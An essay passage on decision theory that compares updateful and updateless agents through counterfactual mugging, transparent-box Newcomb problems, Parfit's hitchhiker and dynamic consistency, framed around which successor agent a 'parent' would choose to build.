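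Suppose the successor will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A successor that pays expects $4,950 · (1 − p), and one that refuses expects $10,000 · p. Paying is the better policy if p is below about 33%, or equivalently if Omega is more than about twice as likely as No-mega. A commenter who did this calculation with a price of $1,000 got a threshold of 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent that knows these odds will refuse Omega when No-mega is likely enough. The best policy therefore depends on which predictors the prior includes, but No-mega isn't a counterexample to choosing policies by the prior.

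Some commenters reply that once Omega appears, No-mega can be ignored. An updateful agent may reason this way, but a parent choosing a policy in advance can't, because in a different situation No-mega rewards agents who would refuse Omega. The parent has to compare how likely each being was at the outset. In Nesov's description, only Omega exists. Outside the thought experiment, nobody has much evidence about either. One commenter imagines a third being that gives $10,000 only to people who would get nothing from No-mega.

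Demski develops the objection with Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. An agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to end up there or on Earth. The lizards will reward it generously if its policy is to act updatefully on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an agent using UDT will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even after seeing that it isn't in Lizard World. A prior broad enough to learn from will usually give some weight to many strange worlds like this one.

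A commenter on the essay suggests that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski agrees that the essay overstated the problem but doubts that everything would cancel. Unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, Demski expects that possibilities the agent has already ruled out will often influence its actions more than what it knows about its surroundings. Another commenter points out that an ordinary Bayesian could also be swayed by a strange hypothesis, such as a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski thinks UDT has the more serious problem, because an updateful agent on Earth can at least stop considering Lizard World.

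### Whose 50%?

The figure of $4,950 depends on a 50% probability of heads, but by the time Omega asks for money, the agent knows this probability is out of date. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, written by the LessWrong user MBlume in July 2009, raises this difficulty by replacing the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 units had it been blue. The agent has spent years investigating the marble's colour, and its estimate of the probability has risen and fallen. Unknown to the agent, other people have been betting on the colour in a prediction market. Omega now reveals that the marble is blue and shows the agent the market's price history.

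When the stakes are equal, the value of a policy of paying depends on the probability of red. Its expected value is 200 units if that probability is 60%, and −200 if it is 40%. One commenter recommends using whatever the agent believes now, but the agent now knows that the marble is blue, so this amounts to refusing. Another says that what Omega reveals about the colour shouldn't count, but admits that it is hard to say which of the earlier evidence should. The problem is easy to miss with Nesov's figures, because the prize is so large compared with the price that any probability of heads above about 1% favours paying.

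The coin doesn't have to be physically random. Nesov allows Omega to know the result in advance, as long as the agent's own probability was 50%. A commenter adds that Omega must not use that knowledge to decide whether to play. If Omega played only when it foresaw tails, agents who pay would never win the prize, and the policy of paying would have an expected loss of $50 under the prior. Another commenter suggests using a distant digit of pi, which is already fixed but which neither Omega nor the agent has calculated.

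If there is an actual parent, the relevant probability is the one it holds when it builds the successor. Parents with different information may therefore want different successors. In the marble case, a parent that thinks red is 60% likely will build a payer, while one that has seen and trusts a market price of 40% will build a refuser. A parent that already knows the coin landed tails has no reason to build a payer for that toss. Nesov makes a similar exception for an agent built only for a world in which the coin lands tails, since neither its prior nor its utility function includes heads.

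The answer is less clear for an agent that has no parent and tries to follow the policy it would have chosen earlier. In the original thread, MBlume proposed doing whatever one's past self would have committed to with perfect knowledge, then noticed that perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it extremely unclear how much an agent should imagine forgetting before it evaluates policies. Demski observes that the usual statement of the puzzle doesn't settle this either. Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails, and people analysing the case then construct a prior in which heads is still 50% likely.

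## What changes when the successor can see into Newcomb's boxes?

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes produces a conflict between parent and successor like the one in counterfactual mugging, but without a coin toss. The successor's own policy determines how likely it is to find a box full of money.

### Opaque and transparent boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 (Yudkowsky, 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). An agent faces a small box that visibly contains $1,000 and a large, opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box.

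EDT takes only the large box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. CDT takes both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, calculate that EDT takes one box if the predictor is wrong less than 49.95% of the time. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

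Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described a variant in which the agent first takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Later authors usually make both boxes transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), use a version from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, in which the large box contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it was full. The contents don't depend on what the agent would do after seeing that it was empty.

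### The arithmetic

Suppose the successor sees that the large box is full. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both for the same reason as before. EDT now does too, because the successor can already see the money, so its choice gives no further evidence about whether the money is there. If the large box is empty, both theories also recommend taking both boxes, because $1,000 is better than nothing.

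The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so a successor built on either theory almost never sees a full box and usually leaves with $1,000. EDT's calculation makes sense only if the predictor has some chance of error. If the predictor were perfect, an agent looking at a full box would have to condition on taking both boxes, which would have probability zero.

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose the parent chooses a successor before the predictor examines it. One candidate takes only the large box when it is full, but takes both when it is empty, since it then has nothing to gain by leaving the $1,000. The other candidate always takes both. Their expected gains are:

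One-boxer: q · $1,000,000 + (1 − q) · $1,000

Two-boxer: (1 − q) · $1,001,000 + q · $1,000

The parent prefers the one-boxer if the predictor's accuracy, q, is above about 0.50025. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the one-boxer expects $990,010 and the two-boxer $11,000, so the parent would spend up to $979,010 to replace the two-boxer. The threshold is slightly lower than the ordinary problem's 0.5005 because this one-boxer still collects $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty.

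When the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxers almost always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. A one-boxer does badly only when the predictor is wrong, whereas someone who pays in counterfactual mugging loses money even when the predictor is right.

### When the policy changes the odds

The parent's expected utility is

E[u | π] = P(full | π) · u(full, π(full)) + P(empty | π) · u(empty, π(empty))

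The successor's response to a full box, π(full), affects the payoff in the first term and both probabilities. P(full | π) is q if the successor would take only the large box when it sees that box is full, and 1 − q if it would take both. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of leaving the small box behind costs $1,000 when the large box is full, but raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%.

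With transparent boxes, unlike in counterfactual mugging, the payoff depends only on what the boxes contain and which ones the agent takes. The agreement result fails here because the policy affects the probability of each observation. It fails for the same reason in the blackmail case, but there the wrong policy makes a bad observation likely instead of making a good one rare.

The parent also doesn't need a separate prior for the contents of the large box, though it needed one for the colour of the marble in the urn. It can work out the chance that the box is full from the successor's policy and the predictor's accuracy.

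The two-boxer's estimates are always correct. Suppose a parent keeps records of 1,000 games. In about 990 of them, the successor estimates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000, and receives $1,000. In the other ten or so, it estimates $1,001,000 and receives that. In every game, taking only the large box would have brought in $1,000 less. The parent would find no error to correct, and making the successor better at estimating payoffs wouldn't help. The loss appears only in comparison with a one-boxer, which would have seen about 990 full boxes. The two-boxer rarely sees a full box because it acts on its estimates, even though they are accurate.

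*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) distinguishes two experiments that compare one-boxing with two-boxing. If the experimenter varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the theory that agents use and lets the predictor respond to each, agents whose theory tells them to take one box end up much richer. A parent can choose which theory its successor uses, but once the successor faces the boxes, it can choose only its act. Defenders of two-boxing accept these results and reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

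### Why CDT and EDT now agree

In the ordinary problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so it has nothing to update on and its policy amounts to a single act. CDT and EDT disagree only about whether to treat the act as evidence of a full box, and this disagreement no longer matters once the agent sees the million.

The remaining choice is whether to use the probabilities the agent has after looking or those it had before. An updateless agent that expects the prediction to vary with its policy will take only the large box, even when it sees that both boxes are full. Being updateless isn't enough by itself, because an updateless agent that regarded the prediction as fixed whatever its policy would still take both.

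Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) often point out that EDT agents end up richer than causal ones in the ordinary problem. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that the same argument counts against EDT in the transparent version. An agent who uses EDT before the game to rank ways of deciding will rank always taking only the large box above following EDT. Meacham considers only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same goals and follow their theory reliably, so the result isn't a case of what Briggs calls self-doubt.

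In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz reports that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were using EDT's reasoning. Their argument was that a commitment to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put the million in the box, which is how a parent would see it. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supported taking one box when both were transparent. This is only one class, but it suggests that some people who agree with EDT in the ordinary problem do so for reasons that don't count under EDT.

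Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is an exception to the division between updateful and updateless agents. It treats a decision as the output of a computation, and the predictor may also have worked out that output. An agent using this theory can update on seeing a full box and still ask what the box would have contained if the computation had produced a different output. It concludes that the box would have been empty, so it takes only the large box. In counterfactual mugging, the same agent refuses to pay, because a different output would have changed its winnings only if the coin had landed heads, and the agent has ruled out heads by updating.

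### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the traveller will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and pay the driver. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The traveller considers being left to die as bad as losing $1,000,000.

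Once in the city, a traveller who follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying. A traveller who knows this in advance can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably detect a false promise and leave. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and keeping the fare corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, and one who wouldn't pay has an expected loss of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as with the boxes. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the traveller's outcomes gives the payoffs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, except that someone left in the desert has no decision to make.

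Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the framing affects people's intuitions, since dying in the desert is a vivid image and refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. But moral concern can also change the decision itself. Even an updateful traveller would pay after reaching the city if they cared more about keeping promises than about $1,000. The two cases match only if the traveller cares about nothing except money and survival.

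Less dramatic versions are common. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who predict whether their employees will be trustworthy. For example, a shopkeeper might give the keys only to an assistant who is unlikely to steal. An assistant who would steal might correctly conclude, once they had the keys, that they would benefit from stealing, but such assistants rarely get the keys.

### What the predictor asks

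The best policy changes if the predictor uses a different rule. Suppose it fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty. The parent then wants a successor that takes both boxes when the large one is full, but takes only the large one when it is empty and so gets nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, this successor's expected payoff is $990,990.

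Under the empty-box rule, this successor has to leave $1,000 behind in only 1% of games, though doing so for an empty box looks even stranger than doing so for a million. Under Drescher's rule, the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind in 99% of games. The empty-box rule resembles blackmail, where an agent known to refuse rarely has to suffer the consequences.

The predictor in Everitt and colleagues' model forecasts the act itself, whatever the agent sees. This causes a problem when the agent's choice depends on what is in the large box. An agent that takes only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty will make either forecast true, while an agent that does the opposite will make either forecast false. In the model, both kinds of agent see a full box half the time. Meacham instead excludes agents that would make correct prediction impossible, and assumes that a stingy predictor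 leaves the box empty for agents that would make either forecast true.

The table gives the expected gain from each policy with a 99% accurate predictor, using Everitt and colleagues' model for the last column.

| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box | Predictor forecasts the act itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
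| Take only the large box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $500,500 |
| Take both if full, only the large box if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $500,500 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

A parent that doesn't know what the predictor asks can build a successor that always takes only the large box. This successor comes within $1,000 of the best policy in each column. An updateful successor always takes both boxes and expects $11,000 in every column.

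### Refusing to look

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that can choose whether to look into an opaque box before deciding what to take. An evidential agent facing several decisions has to settle how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. They define one agent that updates only on its next act and another that updates on its whole future policy. CDT has only one version, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about hidden causes.

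The paper illustrates the difference with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. If the agent updates on its whole policy, it plans not to pet the kitten, treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. If it updates only on its next act, it doesn't make this inference until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first.

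In the box problem, both kinds of agent refuse to look, though they value the plans differently:

| Plan | Value when updating on the next act | Value when updating on the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take only the large box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

For the agent that updates on its next act, choosing to look is no evidence about what the box contains, so it still considers a full box 50% likely. It expects to take both boxes after looking, which makes looking worth $489,000 less than not looking. The agent that updates on its whole policy has no objection to looking and then taking only the large box. But it knows it would abandon this plan once it saw the contents, because taking both would then be worth $1,000 more. Since the paper requires agents to choose plans they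 will still want to carry out later, this agent won't look either, and it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, because it will take both boxes anyway.

Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts doesn't apply here, because the probability of a full box depends on the agent's policy. Even so, looking wouldn't harm the agent if it still took only the large box afterwards. An agent that evaluates whole policies isn't updateless if it reconsiders them after each observation. If such an agent had to send a successor to look and choose on its behalf, it would want one that left the $1,000 behind.

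## Does the parent's disapproval show that the successor reasons badly?

A parent that expects its successor to face transparent boxes would give up a great deal to replace a two-boxer, even one whose estimates are always accurate. Some decision theorists conclude that the two-boxer decides badly. Others hold that the parent is right to want a different successor and that the two-boxer is still right to take both boxes.

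### The argument from consistency

The case against the two-boxer starts from the idea that an agent should be content to keep using its own decision rule. If the agent expects no change in its values and no errors in its beliefs, but would still give something up to have a different rule, then its current rule fails by the agent's own standards.

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent using the rule wishes it had a different one. This is broader than dynamic inconsistency, the conflict between an early plan and a later choice. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its later self would choose differently.

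Inconsistency can cost money. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a game has a 34% chance of continuing past its first round, and a switch determines whether the player then gets the sure $2,400 or the gamble. Before the first round, someone with these preferences will pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, they will pay another penny to set it back.

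CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, a CDT agent expects $1,000 if it keeps its rule and $1,000,000 if it adds an exception for this one problem. EDT has a similar difficulty in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each participant one of two sodas at random. One causes an unnoticed craving for chocolate ice cream and the other a craving for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of past participants who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

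At the ice cream counter, an EDT agent expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, it would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is not evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000, and committing to chocolate is worth $500,000. An EDT parent would therefore want a successor that eats vanilla.

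### Resolute choice

Philosophers had already argued that a rational agent should carry out its best plan even when a later calculation favours abandoning it. Edward McClennen, whose work Yudkowsky discusses, used a two-player game in which Row moves first and either takes a risk or plays safe. Column then either cooperates or exploits Row.

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
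| Row takes a risk | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by exploiting than by cooperating, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which Row takes a risk and Column cooperates. Column could buy a device that forces it to cooperate, which might leave it with 2.8. McClennen calls an agent that plans around its own later choices in this way sophisticated. A resolute Column decides to cooperate, does so without the device, and keeps the full 3. This works only if Row can tell that Column is resolute. Otherwise Row plays safe, and Column gets 1 by cooperating.

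David Gauthier made a more general proposal in 1986. In Greene's reconstruction, if following a plan maximizes expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should later perform the acts the plan includes. Greene points out that Gauthier doesn't specify the earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the proposal recommends taking one box if that time is just before the prediction, and both boxes if it is just after. McClennen's 1990 theory uses the time when the agent actually made its resolution, but an agent that learns of the predictor too late has made no resolution and takes both boxes.

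In work published in 1994, Gauthier retreated to the view that it is rational to follow through on a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never committed to the plan. By this test, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay, since a traveller who had never committed to paying would probably have died in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent should not pay after tails, because paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had never had a policy of paying. Gauthier's later view therefore supports the parent only where the successor has already received the benefit of its disposition.

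### Choosing as one would have bound oneself

Meacham's proposal, cohesive decision theory, doesn't require the agent to have made any earlier commitment. An agent should do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. A comprehensive strategy, S, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its utilities and its options. The value of a strategy is

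CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, where ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the colon can stand for either a causal or an evidential connection. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that strategy assigns to the agent's present problem. This is close to the updateless criterion, since current evidence doesn't change how the agent ranks strategies.

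Several people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences instead of their current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the complaint assumes what it is supposed to prove. The reply is fair, but it gives no positive reason to prefer the initial credences. Meacham relies on the theory's verdicts in particular cases to provide one.

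It is also unclear what the initial credences are. An agent's literal first credences would be an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the credences it ought to have with no evidence. Greene argues that this creates a problem if the theory uses the causal connection. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. A strategy of taking one box helps only an agent that exists before then, so its value depends on the probability that an agent with no evidence should assign to existing before then. One-boxing is the better strategy if this probability is above about 0.001, but it is hard to see how anyone could work out what the probability is. An actual parent doesn't have this problem because it knows what time it is.

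Another result shows that cohesive decision theory doesn't simply describe what a parent would want. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at a bar but expects to give in and drink if they go. Under the theory, they should go, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. Meacham concedes that this is counterintuitive. The theory ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, without accounting for the chance of failing to do so. A parent choosing between real successors has to take that chance into account.

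### Two decision-makers

On the opposing view, the parent and the successor face different decisions, and each can decide correctly. In the causal theorist's version, as Yudkowsky presents it, a CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction, so its preferences over outcomes never reverse. But the effect of its decision changes. An early commitment to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, while a late decision to take one box only leaves $1,000 behind. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, the successor can no longer choose a policy for both sides of the coin.

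Gibbard and Harper add that a good enough predictor can make any kind of irrationality advantageous by rewarding people it expects to be irrational. Yudkowsky accepts that such cases exist. In one, a superintelligence offers an agent a choice between box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box whose label comes first alphabetically, without considering the consequences. An agent that can rewrite its own code should install this rule for the occasion, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than considering consequences.

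Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a rule only in "fair" problems, where every agent that makes the same decision gets the same payoff, however it reached the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, even someone who chooses alphabetically. Greene argues that even if one-boxing is irrational, the predictor does not reward people for being irrational, because it fills the box when it expects one-boxing, not when it expects irrationality. Greene thinks two-boxers should stop claiming otherwise and accept that rational agents end up worse off.

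Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend agents that do badly even without a predictor. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has answered every offer within an hour. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden. Otherwise, she wants as much apple as possible. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so if Eve is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she does better by taking each piece she is offered. She takes them all and is expelled. Meacham assigns the whole apple a value of one and expulsion a value of minus ten, so Eve ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

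Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve makes no mistake. They ask readers to replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cares only about Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so should recommend taking piece 37. If Eve could bind herself, she might commit to taking a million pieces and then stopping. She suffers because she cannot bind herself, and if each of her choices is rational, Arntzenius and colleagues see nothing further to criticize in the sequence.

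Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options, and so faces a different decision problem. Eve would do well in that problem, but that doesn't excuse advice that gets her expelled in the one she actually faces. The excuse would be better if every theory led to her expulsion, but cohesive decision theory permits her to stop after finitely many pieces without binding herself.

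In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden gives a more general reason for treating the parent and the successor separately. Hedden argues that, for the purposes of rationality, a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two different people. On this view, what someone should believe now depends on their present mental state, and their past beliefs matter only through their effects on it. Hedden imagines a teleporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but nobody needs to settle this to work out what each should believe on its evidence.

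That paper is about belief. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) applies a similar view to action. An agent's options are the decisions it can make now, so a whole sequence of acts is never an option. A sequence can turn out badly even if each decision in it was rational, just as two prisoners who each do what is best for themselves can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

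DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses this view against updateless decision theory. He argues that an earlier self that can bind its later self to one-boxing should do so, but that intending the later self to take one box doesn't bind it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Carlsmith had asked why a hitchhiker who would rig a bomb to blow off their own arm unless they paid the driver shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother meets them in the city and the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She cares as much about her child's survival as the hitchhiker does, but her child is already safe and burning the money would achieve nothing.

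### Several conditions under one name

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), shows that "dynamic consistency" can refer to several different conditions, and that CDT may satisfy one and violate another. Two of them are:

- DC1: if a plan is rationally choosable, it is rationally implementable.
- DC3: if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier parts.

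A plan is choosable if an agent choosing among all possible plans could rationally pick it. It is implementable if an agent deciding one step at a time could rationally take each step. The version of CDT that Schwarz mainly examines lets an agent choose an option only if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If several options pass this test, the agent must take one with the highest expected utility among them.

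The counterexample to DC1 combines a version of Newcomb's problem with a bet. One box is always empty, and the other contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can take one box, take both or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees which of these three options the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. If the agent tosses the coin, there is a 50% chance that the second box contains the $100. Before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes the agent took. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

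| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet on accuracy | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss, bet on error | $125 on average | $25 on average |

An agent that planned to take one box and bet on accuracy would be sure the predictor expected one box. It would then see that taking two boxes and betting on error pays $175 instead of $125, so it couldn't settle on its plan. The same reasoning rules out every plan except tossing the coin and betting on error, which is worth $75. But an agent that makes one choice at a time takes one box and then, knowing what it has done and trusting the predictor, bets on accuracy and collects $125. So the only plan an agent can settle on is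 one it won't carry out if it makes one choice at a time.

The planner does worse here than the agent that decides step by step, because the predictor gives it worse options. Schwarz concludes that an agent that can bind its later choices shouldn't do so. So when a plan and a later choice conflict, the plan isn't always the better guide. A parent that treated its choice of plan as evidence about the prediction would avoid the problem, because it would order the successor to take one box and bet on accuracy.

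Schwarz also proves a lemma about continuing a plan. Suppose plan P consists of act A₁ followed by act A₂, and P has the highest causal expected utility for an agent that is certain it will follow P. The comparison covers every other plan, including A₁ followed by some alternative, B₂. So, using that agent's credences,

EU(A₁ then A₂) ≥ EU(A₁ then B₂)

Once the agent has performed A₁, supposing that it will act differently at the second step doesn't change what it did at the first. The inequality therefore reduces to EU(A₂) ≥ EU(B₂), and the rest of the plan is still best for an agent that expects to complete it.

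The lemma makes DC3 true on a permissive form of CDT, which allows any option that looks best supposing the agent chooses it. The stricter form can violate DC3, because carrying out part of a plan removes some alternatives. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent decides whether to press each of two buttons, and the only choosable plan is to press both for $10. Pressing only the first would pay $12 if the predictor expected it, but that plan isn't choosable because pressing neither would then pay $15. Once the agent presses the first button, the $15 is no longer available, so stopping there becomes choosable. Stopping would pay more than pressing the second button, so the agent abandons its plan.

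A commenter on the post offers a case that looks worse for CDT. An agent picks one of three boxes, arranged in a cycle, then either keeps it or pays $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor leaves empty the box it expects the agent to end up with, puts $100 in the box after that, and puts a bill for $100 in the remaining one. However likely the agent thinks it is to keep its box, it calculates that swapping is worth $40 more than keeping. It therefore pays $60 for a box that is almost certainly empty, when keeping its first box would have cost nothing. Schwarz gives two replies but still finds the case worrying. The first is that no plan to keep a particular box is choosable. The second is that an agent that picks its first box at random and sees the result has learned something new, which takes the case outside the conditions.

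All of Schwarz's conditions apply only when the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between its choices. In counterfactual mugging the agent learns how the coin landed, and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes it learns what the boxes contain. A successor that refuses to pay the mugger therefore doesn't violate DC1 or DC3. To show that the successor is inconsistent, the parent needs a stronger condition that also applies after the agent learns something relevant, and a separate argument for that condition.

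### Weighing the two cases

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how to decide whether two agents have made the same decision at different times. He compares only their outcomes. If agents who commit to one box early do exactly as well as agents who choose one box on the spot, then on his test the timing makes no difference, and an agent that wants to commit early but won't take one box later is inconsistent. A causal theorist compares what each decision causes, so the timing matters a great deal. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the choice of test is closely related to the original disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers.

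The argument also applies to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky wrote the paper to defend. An agent using that theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the coin toss it would prefer to be an agent that pays. If reflective inconsistency in a fair problem is a defect, timeless decision theory has it too.

The opposing view has its own drawbacks. If rationality never applies to sequences of choices, then nobody can criticize circular preferences for leading people to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. The usual Dutch book argument for conditioning on new evidence fails for the same reason. Hedden accepts this and replaces conditioning with a rule about what a person's present evidence supports. Eve's case gives some independent reason for caution about such arguments, because Bartha, Barker and Hájek show in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*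 that agents like her can be led into a losing series of trades even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

Greene finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, information and luck, the one that tends to do better seems to be the more rational. This argument is persuasive for transparent boxes, where one-boxers nearly always end up richer. It is less persuasive for counterfactual mugging, where two agents with the same luck have seen the same side of the coin. After tails, the agent that refused to pay is richer, and the dispute is about whether the successor should still care about the average over both outcomes.

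### Act, disposition and design

The parent's disapproval is relevant to three easily confused questions: which act is rational for the successor in its situation, which disposition is best for an agent to have, and which agent is best to build.

In the alphabetical boxes case, it is best to be disposed to choose alphabetically, but that doesn't make the act of choosing alphabetically well reasoned. The alcoholic's case shows that the best disposition may not be the best design. The best disposition is to go to the bar and stay sober, but a parent that can't build a successor with that much self-control does better to build one that stays at home.

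The parent's and successor's incentives can also differ because of timing. Greene considers a prediction made before the agent was born. The agent can't influence this prediction by adopting a one-boxing theory, so Greene says that comparing such agents measures the effects of an "agent generator" and not the rationality of the agents it produces. A parent is an agent generator. If the predictor bases its forecast on the parent's design for the successor, the parent gains by designing a one-boxer, even though the finished successor would gain nothing by becoming one.

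A parent can decide what kind of successor to build without settling which acts are rational. Yudkowsky notes that every decision theory favours committing to one box if the agent can do so before the prediction. Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves, and DiGiovanni grants that an earlier self may have good reason to make its later self updateless. A convinced two-boxer can therefore build a one-boxer without contradiction, provided the predictor has not yet examined the successor.

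The dispute still matters for an agent that nobody could have committed to a policy in advance. DiGiovanni objects that people sometimes recommend updateless choices even when there was no earlier self to want the commitment. Such an agent can't justify an updateless choice by pointing to what a parent gained from building it to choose that way. It needs another reason to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows.

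## What successor would a parent that itself updates build?

A parent can want an updateless successor without being updateless itself. In the examples so far, the parent usually judged policies before anyone had observed anything, but most parents have learned something by the time they build. Suppose a parent updates on what it has learned and then maximizes expected utility. If it expects its successor to meet predictors, it will often choose not to copy itself, and what it builds instead depends on when it builds.

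### Before and after the toss

Suppose Omega will toss a coin at noon and play counterfactual mugging in the evening, after examining whatever successor the parent has built. At 11 a.m., an updateful parent thinks heads is 50% likely. A successor that pays is worth $4,950 to it, and a copy of itself, which would refuse, is worth $0, so it builds the payer. If the parent starts work at 1 p.m., after seeing the coin land tails, a payer is worth −$100 and a refuser $0, so the same rule leads it to build a refuser.

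Let e be everything the parent has observed when it builds, and let o be what the successor may observe later. The parent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[u | e, π] = Σₒ P(o | e, π) · E[u | e, o, π]

The parent's own evidence, e, appears in every term, so situations that e has ruled out get zero weight. The sum runs over later observations, so a situation keeps its weight even if the successor will have ruled it out by the time it acts. In effect, the parent's updated probabilities become the successor's prior, and the successor is updateless about everything it learns afterwards. A successor that the parent builds at 1 p.m. refuses to pay for that day's toss, but it would pay if Omega tossed a new coin the next day and got tails.

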